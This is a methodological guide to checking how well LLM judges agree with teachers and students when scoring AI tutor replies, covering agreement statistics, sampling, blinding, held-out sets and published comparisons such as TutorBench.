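Many papers interpret kappa with labels that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. Values up to 0.20 count as slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 as fair, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, and anything higher as almost perfect. Landis and Koch called these divisions arbitrary. The judge of the 200 replies has "fair" agreement with the teacher, even though it misses 70% of the bad replies. Because of sampling error, a rough 95% confidence interval for its kappa runs from 0.15 to 0.52, so the true agreement could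 be slight, fair or moderate.

Educational testing has stricter rules. They go back to Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, who worked at the American testing organisation ETS and wrote for high-stakes tests in which software scores pupils' answers alongside people. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, describe three criteria from that work that are now in wide use:

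- Weighted kappa, or the correlation, between software and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- It should fall short of human-human agreement by no more than 0.10.
- The standardised mean difference should be no more than 0.15.

The usual argument for 0.70 is that a correlation of that size means the software's scores account for about half of the variance in the human scores (0.70² = 0.49). Weighted kappa equals the correlation only when the two sets of scores have the same mean and spread, and otherwise it is lower. The third criterion is still necessary because weighted kappa can be high even when the two means are far apart. For example, Judge A meets the first criterion with a weighted kappa of 0.71 despite scoring every reply a full point too high.

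To apply the second criterion, the developer needs another teacher to rate the 200 replies. Suppose the second teacher also accepts 150, and the teachers accept the same 135 and reject the same 35. They agree on 85% of replies, with a kappa of 0.60. The judge then fails all three criteria. Its kappa is 0.33, which is 0.27 below the teachers' 0.60, and its standardised mean difference is 0.35. A developer who checked only raw agreement would miss most of this, since the judge's 80% is close to the teachers' 85%.

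The teachers' kappa of 0.60 is also below 0.70. A judge with a kappa of 0.55 would agree with a teacher almost as well as another teacher does, but it would fail the first criterion. Experts often differ in their judgments about good teaching, so the comparison with human-human agreement is fairer for these judgments. However, careless raters set an easy target. *All that Glitters* (2024), a study of ratings of classroom teaching, warns that when researchers use only standard measures, unreliable human labels can hide faults in both the labels and the model.

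Software that passes all the usual criteria may still predict human scores poorly. Casabianca and colleagues discuss a measure called the proportional reduction in mean-squared error. It defines a response's true score as the average it would receive from an unlimited number of human raters. The measure is the share of error removed by predicting true scores from the software's scores instead of predicting the overall average for every response, so 1 would be perfect. They had seen one test question on which the software had a weighted kappa of 0.86 and a standardised mean difference of only 0.01, but the reduction was just 0.25. Calculating the measure requires at least two human ratings for some of the responses, and there is no accepted cut-off.

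If the two teachers are typical of all teachers, the reduction for the 200 replies is −0.11. That means predicting a 75% chance of acceptance for every reply would come closer to teachers' shared opinion than the judge's verdicts do.

Williamson and colleagues treated agreement as one of five kinds of evidence. The other four cover whether the software suits the purpose of the test, how its scores relate to independent measures, whether the scores hold up across tasks and test forms, and how they affect different groups of test-takers. Developers who borrow the three numbers for a tutor or lesson planner often have no equivalent of the other four.

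### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues replace fixed cut-offs with a direct comparison: does the judge match a group of human raters about as well as one of its own members does? The test needs at least three people and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. With Teachers A, B and C, it works as follows:

1. Leave out Teacher A. For each reply, calculate how well the judge matches Teachers B and C, and how well Teacher A matches them. For categories, this is the share of matching verdicts. For numerical scores, it is the typical size of the error.
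2. Record whether the judge did at least as well as Teacher A on that reply, and whether Teacher A did at least as well as the judge. A tie counts for both.
3. Average these results over all replies to get two percentages, one for the judge and one for Teacher A.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from Teacher A's percentage, because the judge is cheaper. Use a paired *t*-test to check whether the judge's percentage is significantly above what remains. If so, the judge "wins" against Teacher A.
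5. Repeat the procedure for Teachers B and C, and correct for having run three tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the teachers, which here means two of the three.

Suppose that on 100 replies the judge and Teacher A tie 80 times, the judge is closer to the other teachers 8 times, and Teacher A is closer 12 times. The judge did at least as well on 88% of replies and Teacher A on 92%. With an allowance of ε = 0.20, the judge has to beat 72%, and it wins comfortably. With ε = 0.10, it has to beat 82%, and it loses because 88% is not significantly above that threshold (*p* = 0.09).

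Calderon and colleagues suggest setting ε at 0.20 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.10 for crowd-workers. They allow a larger ε for experts because replacing them saves more money. The choice of ε largely decides whether a model passes. Across their ten datasets, nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. A developer should therefore fix ε before seeing the results and report it with them.

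With the suggested allowances, at least one of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, passed on nine of the ten datasets. Results also varied within datasets. In one, experts used ten qualities to judge replies offering emotional support to queer teenagers. Every model passed for sensitivity, but all failed for four other qualities, which tended to require emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. A developer should therefore test each criterion of a tutoring rubric separately, since a pass for tone would be little evidence that a model can judge diagnosis.

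Because ties count in the judge's favor, a judge that always answered 5 would pass where the experts gave 89% of summaries a 5. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rarer labels, so that each label counts equally. This correction is essential when the tutor being scored rarely fails.

Another version of the test is for a developer who can afford only one expert. It checks whether the judge's scores or those of non-experts, such as trainee teachers, are closer to the expert's. Almost any judge would look good against weak non-experts, so the result is convincing only if the developer reports who the non-experts were.

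Another practical obstacle is that all the raters must have rated the same items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version without this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human ratings each, replaces one rating per item with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If three teachers have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed group must have an alpha reliably above 0.56. The judge of the 200 replies would fail if it matched each teacher 80% of the time and a third teacher agreed with the other two as closely as they agree with each other, because swapping it in would lower alpha to about 0.43.

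Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough, but they advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2. In their simulations, even a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1.

They also tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With each model's best prompt, 95 of the 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. Results depended heavily on the task, as all 11 judges of text passed on one set of restaurant reviews but failed on a set of persuasiveness ratings. None of the datasets was about teaching, so the results can't show whether a current model would pass on tutoring replies.

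### One pass and 38 failures

Two applications in education had opposite results. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied how 116 French middle-school pupils used AI chatbots to solve science problems. They wanted GPT-4o to rate the chatbots' responses and score the pupils' final answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct. Before using GPT-4o on the full dataset, they set criteria for reliability and had people rate a random tenth of the items.

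GPT-4o met the criteria on both tasks. Adding its scores to the human raters' scores raised alpha from 0.763 to 0.825 for the chatbots' responses and from 0.740 to 0.752 for the pupils' answers. Such a rise means that the judge agrees with people at least as well as they agree with one another. In the alternative annotator test, GPT-4o won against every human rater on both tasks.

A thesis project at the University of Padua in 2025–26 used Gemini 2.5 models to rate transcripts of maths lessons on 38 dimensions of teaching quality, and compared the models with expert raters using tests based on Krippendorff's alpha. It varied the detail of the scoring guide, the use of examples, the type of reasoning and the model version. Better prompts helped, but no configuration reached the experts' reliability on any of the 38 dimensions. The models could still rank teachers and lessons correctly by overall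 quality, another case of good system-level agreement alongside poor item-level agreement.

The difference in tasks probably explains most of the contrast. A short science answer is right, partly right or wrong, and a rater can usually tell from the answer itself. To rate a maths lesson, a rater has to follow a long conversation and infer what the teacher was trying to do. *Measuring Teaching with LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that language models had not yet managed to apply the observation instruments schools use with real teachers. Gemini 2.5 was newer than GPT-4o, so the model's age doesn't explain the failure.

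Neither result establishes what a judge of AI tutors can do in December 2026, because both models are old and the Padua project rated human teaching. But "Does this reply identify the misconception?" seems closer to the lesson ratings than to the science answers, so criteria of that kind will probably be harder for a judge to pass than criteria about correctness.

### Matching the threshold to the decision

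A developer choosing between versions of a tutor can tolerate a low kappa and a large level difference, because the judge will still rank the versions correctly as long as its leniency varies less between them than their true quality does. The judge's level difference rises from 6 points for version W to 12 for version X, but the teacher's pass rate falls by 10 points, so the judge still ranks W first. If the judge had been 12 points more lenient towards X than towards W, it would have ranked X first.

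The useful check is to have teachers rate a sample from every version, then compare the differences between versions in their ratings with those in the judge's scores. Rank correlation is informative only with a fair number of tools, because a judge that ordered tools at random would put two in the right order half the time, four once in 24 attempts and five once in 120.

If the judge is used to flag failures, the developer should set a minimum detection rate and a maximum number of false alarms. Both depend on how serious an error would be. A tutor that teaches a false rule does more harm than one with a slightly cold tone, so the minimum detection rate should be higher for false rules. The judge in the example would be poor at flagging failures, because at the same rates it would miss 1,750 of the 2,500 bad replies in every 10,000.

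But the same judge could help a teacher decide what to read first, because 75% of the replies it flags are bad, compared with 25% of all replies. Estimating a detection rate precisely requires a sample with many failures. With only 50 rejected replies, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's 30% detection rate runs from about 19% to 44%.

Approving a release depends on the pass rate. If the developer requires teachers to accept at least 85% of replies, this tutor would qualify on the judge's pass rate of 90% but not on the teacher's 75%. The level difference plus its margin of error has to be smaller than the amount by which the judge's pass rate exceeds the requirement, which is 5 points here. The level difference is 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 21, so it is too large.

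The rule of 0.15 standard deviations would be too loose for this developer. When teachers accept 75% of replies, it allows a difference of 6.5 percentage points, which is more than the lead. A large level difference is less of a problem if it is well measured, because the developer can use the human ratings to correct the pass rate. An average can hide a few dangerous replies, so a release also needs a separate minimum detection rate for serious failures.

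The alternative annotator test is useful for a developer or researcher who would otherwise pay another teacher to rate the remaining items. It shows whether the judge can replace that teacher in the group, but it can't show that the group is right. Where teachers disagree for defensible reasons, a cut-off can't be used to decide whose rating the judge should match.

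## How should a comparison with teachers or students be set up?

Suppose a developer asks a teacher to rate 50 replies that pupils complained about, shows the judge's score beside each one, and rewords the judge's prompt until the judge and teacher agree on 90% of them. That 90% is a poor guide to how the judge will do on other replies, because replies that draw complaints are not typical, the teacher saw the judge's scores before rating, and the developer fitted the prompt to those 50 replies. The steps below avoid these faults, in the order a developer would take them.

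### Decision and raters

The developer first writes down which decision the scores will inform, because the decision determines what people must rate. Approving a release requires a random sample of that release's replies. Flagging failures requires a sample with many failures. Choosing between two versions of a tutor requires ratings of both, preferably of replies to the same pupil questions.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated an LLM judge scoring feedback on 60 practice job interviews from an old version of a tool and a new version that wrote more briefly. The judge agreed well with a human rater (an intraclass correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect) but favored longer feedback, so it scored the new version 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale. A correction based on 15 human ratings per version put the new version 1.43 points ahead,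 close to the 1.5 points built into the simulation. Human ratings of the old version alone couldn't have revealed the problem, because the bias mattered only when the length changed.

The raters should know the subject and the pupils. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of automated graders, three administrative assistants marked 47 school essays with the experts' rubric. Their average error against the expert marks, normalised so that different scales can be compared, was 0.159. GPT-4o's was 0.119 on the full set of 235 essays. If the assistants' marks had been the standard, some of the errors attributed to GPT-4o would have been the assistants' mistakes.

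For an AI tutor, suitable raters are teachers of the same subject and age group, including some of the pupils' own teachers. People who built the tool or wrote the judge's prompt should not rate, because they have a stake in the result. Before they start, all raters should practise on the same 10 or 20 replies and discuss their differences. The results should exclude these practice replies.

### Random and targeted samples

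A random sample gives every reply a known chance of selection, so rates in the sample are fair estimates of the rates in all the tool's output. Developers often validate a judge on whatever items are available instead, a practice Kim (2026) criticises in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*.

Random samples contain few rare failures. If 1% of replies teach a false rule, a random sample of 200 will contain two on average, and about 13% of such samples will contain none. The developer therefore needs a second sample of suspected severe cases. These can come from complaints, keyword searches and replies to which a teacher has deliberately added an error. Replies that the judge flagged are useful too, but they can't be the only source, since they exclude every failure the judge missed.

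The two samples must stay apart in the calculations. Take the judge from the earlier example, which rejected 10% of the algebra tutor's replies, and suppose that a developer has a teacher rate equal numbers of accepted and rejected replies:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Replies the teacher rates | 100 | 100 |
| Of those, the teacher rejects | 19 | 75 |

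Among the 200 rated replies, the judge caught 75 of the 94 that the teacher rejected, or 80%. But each reply in the sample that the judge accepted represents 90 replies, and each one it rejected represents only 10. In the full set, the teacher would therefore reject about 1,710 of the replies the judge accepted and 750 of those it rejected, so the judge's detection rate across all replies is about 750 out of 2,460, or 30%. Weighting each rating by the number of replies it represents corrects the detection rate if the developer chose replies at random within each group and recorded the group sizes.

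Balanced samples can also inflate agreement figures. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for models used in education, had people rate 300 responses balanced across models and across the score range. The sample included enough poor responses to test the judge on, and the judge's weighted kappa with the human ratings averaged 0.83. The same judge's kappa would probably be lower on a random sample of everyday output, because quality usually varies less there and a narrower range tends to lower weighted kappa.

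Kim shows that a developer can save human effort by having people rate more of the kinds of items on which the judge predicts their ratings poorly, but the saving is often small. In Kim's calculations, it reached 12.9% when the squared correlation between judge and human ratings was 0.8 for one kind of item and 0.1 for the other, but was just over 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. For a first comparison, a simple random sample takes only a little more human effort and is much harder to get wrong.

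### Context and blinding

The judge and the raters should see the same material, so that a disagreement reflects a difference in judgement. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, the expert and the judge both compared an AI reply with a reference answer, and neither saw the student's question.

A teacher can't forget what she knows about a pupil, so it helps to ask her for two ratings. She bases the first only on the material given to the judge. For the second, she adds her knowledge of the pupil and notes what changed. If the judge matches the first rating but not the second, it lacks information that rewording the rubric won't supply.

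Raters should not see the judge's score. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd-workers labelled the themes in quotes from community conversations, some alone and others with suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers then scored the models against the majority labels using F1, which counts both wrong and missed labels and equals 1 for a perfect match. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

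The suggestions also made the workers agree more with one another. When the interface pre-highlighted GPT-4's labels, the share of its suggestions that all five workers accepted rose from 8% to 38%. Showing raters the judge's output can therefore inflate both the judge's agreement with people and the agreement among people that is used as the baseline.

Teachers may resist suggestions better than crowd-workers do, but suggestions can still influence them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score that was labelled as either AI-generated or human. When the original score was too harsh, the teachers' revised score was 22% further from a fair mark if the original was labelled as AI-generated, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by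 teachers*. For lenient scores, the label made no significant difference.

The argument for showing raters the judge's score is that blind rating is tiring. *RobustMAD* (2026), a test of anomaly-detection assistants, gave experts GPT-5's score and explanation for 370 answers and asked only whether they agreed. The paper argues that giving five separate blind scores per answer would exhaust the experts, and that a smaller sample would be too small to be useful. Asking for one blind verdict per reply seems a better compromise. It is also unclear whether suggestions save time. In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, workers took 54 seconds per item alone and 66 to 79 seconds on the same material with GPT-4's suggestions, although the groups given suggestions had one extra question to answer.

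Raters should not know who wrote the text. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which teachers read AI-written messages with randomly assigned labels. They rated the messages labelled as AI less credible, less useful and less fair, and 73% preferred the message labelled as a teacher's. In *GenAI or Teacher?*, 73 university students rated AI and teacher feedback about equally until they learned the source, then lowered their ratings of the AI feedback and raised their ratings of the teacher feedback.

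Removing the label doesn't stop people from guessing. Jacobsen and colleagues gave 273 trainee teachers one unlabelled message each, written by an expert, a peer or an LLM. Only 36% recognised the LLM's messages, barely above chance, and their guesses tracked the message's length rather than its quality. Yet those who thought a person had written an LLM's message rated it more highly. A developer who mixes human and AI replies should ask raters at the end who they think wrote each one, then check whether the ratings vary with the guesses. If all the replies come from AI, the developer should instead hide which version of the tool produced each one.

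### Shared ratings and held-out items

At least two people should independently rate a shared subset of items to provide the human-human baseline. In *ELBench*, that baseline was an average weighted kappa of 0.856, so the judge's 0.83 was almost as good. The developer should choose the shared items at random from the main sample, because a set of easy items would make the baseline too high.

The developer then divides the human-rated items into a calibration set, for adjusting the judge's prompt or rubric, and a held-out set, for testing the result. Arawjo counts even informal changes as use of the data, such as rewording a sentence after glancing at the disagreements. Trying many prompts and keeping the best also uses the data, and can inflate the measured accuracy. If ten prompts each had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, the best would score about 88% on a set of 50 items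 by luck alone. Real prompts share many errors, so the inflation is usually smaller.

In the programming-course study, an expert scored 100 replies from 0 to 5, and the researchers adjusted the judge's prompt until its scores stopped getting closer to the expert's. They then reported agreement on the same 100 replies, with 55% exact matches and a weighted kappa of 0.655. Agreement on new replies is probably lower, because the prompt was tuned to fit these.

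Artificial items are a tempting substitute when human ratings are scarce. Dev and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write responses to match target scores and kept those to which o4-mini gave the intended score. An expert corrected any labels that looked wrong. A program called DSPy then revised the grading prompt to reduce error on this synthetic set. The table compares the original rubric with the optimised prompt on the real school essays, where a lower error is better:

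| Judge | Error with original rubric | Error with optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.137 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.202 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.300 |

Dev and colleagues suggest that the optimised prompts overfitted to peculiarities of the synthetic set that the real essays lacked. They didn't test this explanation separately, and all five models are old by the standards of December 2026. Whatever the cause, four of the five judges got worse, and detecting this required real essays with expert marks.

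All replies to one pupil should go into the same set, either the one used to tune the judge's prompt or the held-out one, because a prompt tuned on some of those replies has an advantage on the rest. A developer who changes the judge after seeing the held-out results needs new held-out items for the next test.

### What sample size buys

The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, which Arawjo recommends for pass rates in small samples, for a judge that agrees with a teacher on 80% of the rated replies:

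| Rated replies | 95% interval for agreement | Width in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58% to 92% | 34 |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 22 |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 16 |
| 200 | 74% to 85% | 11 |
| 800 | 77% to 83% | 6 |

Twenty replies are too few to tell a nearly useless judge from an excellent one. Going from 20 to 200 replies narrows the uncertainty interval by two-thirds, and halving it again takes about four times as many ratings. Even if the judge agrees with the raters on all 30 replies in a sample, the interval for the agreement rate extends down to 89%.

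Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 human ratings for each version of a tool, with 15 as the absolute minimum. Those numbers are for correcting a judge's average scores, and estimating a detection rate takes more. Small sets can give unstable results, as in *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), which uses questions from Japan's national school assessment. Two people who scored GPT-5's open-ended maths answers agreed 70% of the time, yet their kappa was 0.00. The Japanese-language section had only four open-ended questions, and the paper advises caution about using its judge, GPT-4o, for that section.

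The intervals are valid only if the replies are independent. Replies from the same conversation resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of replies from separate conversations. The formula for the effective number of judges on a panel applies here, with replies from the same conversation in place of judges. If the developer takes five replies from each of 40 conversations and results from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 replies carry as much information as 200 / 1.8, or about 111, independent ones. Taking one reply from each of 200 conversations avoids this loss.

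### Version records and the success criterion

Before the judge scores the held-out items, the developer should record the judge's exact model version, prompt and settings, the rubric, the context supplied and the version of the tutor. An agreement figure applies only to that combination. A company may update the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and without a record, nobody could tell whether a later change in scores came from the tutor or the judge. The programming-course study printed its judge's full prompt but didn't name the model, so another university could not repeat the check.

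The success criterion also has to be in writing by then. It should state the main measure, the threshold, the groups to compare, and the rule for excluding raters or items. Otherwise a developer with six measures can choose the one that passes. *ProactBench* (2026), a general test of assistants, handled exclusions well. It set a quality rule for crowd-workers in advance and reported the weighted kappa between GPT-5.4 and the workers both before (0.48) and after (0.50) the rule removed one person.

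### Ratings from students

Only students can say whether a reply answered the question they had in mind. But most live tools collect ratings through an optional button, and the students who press it differ from those who don't.

Suppose students find 8,000 of 10,000 replies helpful. If they press thumbs-up on 2% of the helpful replies and thumbs-down on 10% of the others, the developer receives 160 positive and 200 negative ratings. Only 44% of the ratings are positive, although students found 80% of the replies helpful. Collecting more ratings would make the 44% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 80%.

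It is better to ask students for a rating after randomly selected replies, remind those who don't answer, and report the response rate. Suppose the tool asks 500 students, 300 answer, and 240 of those are positive. Then 80% of the students who answered were satisfied, but the figure for all 500 could be anywhere from 48%, if everyone who didn't answer was dissatisfied, to 88%, if they were all satisfied. Comparing the students who answered with those who didn't, by age, subject and use of the tool, can make one end of that range more plausible. To compare two versions of the tool, the developer can have the same students rate both. In Arawjo's simulations, paired comparisons like this were the most reliable when the labelled items were not a random sample.

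A thumbs-up can't be converted into a rubric score. The button offers two choices and no stated criterion, so a student may be rating the hint, the tone or the speed of the reply. If a developer counts a 4 or 5 from the judge as a thumbs-up, that cut-off is arbitrary and affects the agreement figure. It is cleaner to ask students and the judge the same question, such as "Did this reply answer what the student asked?" If the clicks have already been collected, the developer can calculate how often a reply with a thumbs-up has a higher judge score than a reply with a thumbs-down. The result would be 50% if the scores were unrelated to the clicks.

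Students using an AI tutor know that it is AI, so blinding is impossible in live use. It isn't clear how much this distorts their ratings. Glessmer (2026), summarising an experiment by Nazaretsky and colleagues, writes that students recognised poor feedback from people but were less critical of AI feedback, which they rated by how credible they considered AI. In *Quality counts?*, 173 university students rated better feedback more highly whatever its label, although an AI label lowered their trust in its source. The AI label should affect comparisons between versions of a tutor less than comparisons with human help, provided every version carries the same label.

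Consent and privacy limit what raters can see. In the programming-course study, researchers drew 200 of 1,140 student questions at random and then dropped 30, some for poor quality and others because they contained personal information that European law barred the researchers from sending to a model provider. Such exclusions can bias a sample, since a pupil who mentions an illness or a learning difficulty may need a different kind of reply. Removing names and other identifying details preserves more of the sample than deleting whole items. If outside raters are not allowed to see a pupil's needs or history, the pupil's own teacher can often rate those replies. The developer should report how many items were excluded and why.

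### Age, subject and language background

A judge can agree well with teachers overall but poorly on replies to some pupils. In an invented sample of 200 replies, the judge agrees with the teacher on 126 of 150 replies to pupils who speak English at home and on 34 of 50 replies to other pupils. Overall agreement is 80%, but it is 84% for the first group and 68% for the second. The judge's overall average score can even match the teacher's when the judge is too lenient on replies to one group and too strict on replies to the other, because the errors cancel out.

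How well a judge agrees with human raters probably varies with the pupil's age and the subject. Wording that suits a 15-year-old may confuse a 9-year-old, and a judge that doesn't know the pupil's age can't penalise it. A maths reply usually contains a step that anyone can check, while ratings of essay advice depend more on taste.

Most of the recent evidence concerns language. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers and GPT-5.2 rated 100 samples of AI language tutoring in ten African languages. The native speakers usually gave higher scores, especially for teaching effectiveness and language accuracy. The gap was smaller for coherence and naturalness. The two sets of ratings differed more for Yoruba and Zulu than for some of the other languages. The differences between individual languages are uncertain with so few samples of each, but applying a single correction to GPT-5.2's scores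 in all ten would be unsafe.

Studies outside tutoring also suggest that an LLM judge's reliability depends on the language. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), models picked the better of two answers to exam-style questions in 15 languages. They were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in African ones. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes very low agreement between an LLM judge and people in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. It also describes at least one study that didn't check its judge against people.

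A judge's scores should be compared with human ratings separately for each student group, even if the judge has been told to be fair. *EduFair-Bench* compares how AI tutors treat students from different backgrounds, and its judge prompt includes an instruction to ignore the student's gender, language and circumstances entirely. That may reduce prejudice, but it could also stop a judge from noticing that a reply is too wordy for someone still learning English. Only human ratings within each group can show which effect is larger. A balanced sample isn't enough if the results aren't also broken down by group. Dev and colleagues sampled their essays across school grades and demographic groups, but they reported one error figure per judge for all the essays together.

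A judge's agreement with human raters can be lower for one group even if the judge doesn't treat that group worse. The University of Cambridge reports that AI systems put 63% of psychology essays from Cambridge into the right degree class, compared with 53% from Nottingham and 35% from Manchester Metropolitan. The researchers suspect this is because Cambridge had the narrowest range of grades, and matches are easier when most essays get similar marks. These systems were grading students' work, but the same caution applies to scores of a tutor's replies. For each group, the developer should report human-human agreement and the level difference as well as the judge's agreement.

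Differences between small groups are hard to estimate precisely. In the invented sample, the 16-point gap between 84% and 68% has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 31 points. A developer should choose one or two comparisons in advance and sample enough replies for each, because splitting 200 replies by age, subject and language at once would leave only a few in each group.

### A plan for a school with 200 rated replies

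In this invented case, a secondary school uses an AI maths tutor with pupils aged 11 to 14. Half of the tutor's replies go to pupils who speak another language at home.

| Step | What the school does |
|---|---|
| Decision | Asks whether the judge can choose which replies a teacher reads each week |
| Raters | Appoints two maths teachers who know the pupils and did not build the tool |
| Sample | Draws 160 conversations at random, half from each language group, and takes one reply from each: 40 for calibration and 120 held out, with no pupil in both sets. Adds 40 suspected severe failures |
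| Context | Gives judge and teachers the same task, working and earlier messages, with names removed |
| Blinding | Hides the judge's scores and shuffles the replies |
| Ratings | Asks for one accept-or-reject verdict per reply. Both teachers rate 60 of the held-out replies and split the other 140 |
| Calibration | Adjusts the judge's prompt on the 40 calibration replies only |
| Record | Saves the model version, prompt, settings, rubric and tutor version, then changes nothing |
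| Criterion | Requires the judge to catch at least 70% of the held-out replies that teachers reject, flag at most 20% of those they accept, and miss no confirmed severe failure |
| Groups | Reports agreement and level difference for each language group |
| Pupils | Asks "Did this answer your question?" after a random tenth of replies, and reports the answers and response rate separately |

Each teacher gives 130 verdicts, which takes about six and a half hours at three minutes each. For the 60 shared replies, the school decides beforehand which teacher's verdict counts in the main results and uses the other verdict to measure agreement between teachers.

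If the teachers reject 30 of the 120 held-out replies, the judge passes if it flags 21 of them and no more than 18 of the other 90. A teacher who read those 39 replies would find 21 bad ones, compared with about 10 in 39 replies chosen at random. The detection rate of 70% would still be uncertain, with an interval from 52% to 83%. This performance is good enough for deciding which replies to read first, but too weak for deciding which replies pupils may see.

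If agreement were 80%, the interval would be 72% to 86% overall and 68% to 88% in each language group, so the plan would detect only a large gap between the groups. The severe cases are also a limited test, because a judge that misses none of 30 teacher-confirmed cases could still miss up to about one in ten such failures. If the judge fails and the school rewrites the judge's prompt, the school can use all 200 replies for calibration but will need a new held-out set for the next test.

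## How closely do judges match teachers on tutoring responses?

Published comparisons suggest that LLM judges match human raters well on a tutor's tone and on whether a reply makes a specific point, but less well on whether the reply would help the pupil learn. Few of the human raters were classroom teachers, most samples were small, and none of the studies tested the strongest models of December 2026.

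### TutorBench's two results

The largest comparison comes from TutorBench, where experts wrote separate criteria for each tutoring situation. For 250 of these situations, Srinivasa and colleagues collected three ratings on each of 2,475 pass-or-fail criteria from a pool of 69 experts. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. Two experts agreed 75% of the time on average, and the judge agreed with the experts 78% of the time. If about half of the criteria passed, kappa would be roughly 0.50 between experts and 0.56 between the judge and the experts. By this measure, the judge could replace a typical expert.

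The researchers also compared the judge with the experts' majority verdict, using only the 1,900 critical criteria. The judge had an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.91 for the best single expert.

F1 combines two rates. If a pass is the verdict of interest, precision is the share of the judge's passes that the experts also passed, and recall is the share of the experts' passes that the judge passed too:

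F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the earlier example of 200 algebra replies, the judge and the teacher both accepted 145, the judge alone accepted 35 and the teacher alone accepted 5. Precision is 145/180 = 0.81, recall is 145/150 = 0.97, and F1 is 0.88. None of these figures uses the 15 replies that both rejected. If the developer wants to find bad replies and counts rejections instead, the same judge has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.30 and an F1 of 0.43.

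An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing which verdict is treated as the positive class and how common that verdict is. Srinivasa and colleagues report neither for the 1,900 criteria. If half of the criteria passed and "pass" was the positive class, a judge that passed everything would score 0.67.

The two results lead to different conclusions mainly because they compare the judge with different experts. The 75% is an average over all the experts, while the 0.91 is the best expert's score. A judge can easily be better than a typical expert and worse than the best one. The best expert's score also came from 321 criteria, which may have been easier than the full 1,900.

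The majority vote may give the experts another advantage, because each expert's own vote helps form the majority and the judge has no vote. Suppose three experts rate eight criteria. They all agree on five, and each is outvoted on one of the other three. Any two of them agree on six of the eight, or 75%, as in TutorBench, but each expert matches the majority on seven, or 88%. A fair test would compare both the expert and the judge with the other experts only, as the alternative annotator test does. Srinivasa and colleagues describe no such step, so some of the gap between 0.82 and 0.91 may come from counting each expert's own vote in the majority.

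The researchers tried several models as the judge and chose Claude Sonnet 4 because it matched the human ratings best. If they used the same 250 situations to make that choice, the 78% figure is probably a little too high.

What the judge had to decide also matters. In one TutorBench situation, a student rounds too early while predicting an elk's weight. One criterion requires the tutor's reply to name the early rounding as the core error, and another requires it to give the correct product to two decimal places. The expert who wrote these criteria had already worked out what went wrong, so the judge only has to check whether the reply says so. The researchers tagged 13,673 of the benchmark's criteria as objective and 1,547 as subjective, and the 78% figure pools both kinds. TutorBench is good evidence that a 2025 judge could check a reply against an expert's diagnosis, but much weaker evidence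 that the judge could make the diagnosis itself.

### Caring and usefulness

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) scores separately qualities that TutorBench combines. The researchers used GPT-4o to score replies to real maths mistakes by pupils in the first to fifth grades. To check the scores, they recruited four undergraduates and four PhD students with an average of 35 months' experience of maths tutoring. These tutors rated 40 replies from 0 to 10 on three qualities, without knowing how each reply had been produced. Six tutors rated each reply, and the researchers compared their average with GPT-4o's average over ten runs.

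| Quality | Rank correlation between judge and tutors | Reliability of the tutors' average |
|---|---|---|
| Caring | 0.79 | 0.81 and 0.78 |
| Usefulness | 0.54 | 0.82 and 0.82 |
| Sounding human | 0.53 | 0.64 and 0.58 |
| Overall | 0.71 | 0.81 and 0.77 |

The reliability figures are intraclass correlations, one for each of the two sets of 20 replies that the tutors rated. They help explain the judge's results, because the tutors did not agree closely about which replies sounded human, and no judge's scores can correlate strongly with a noisy average.

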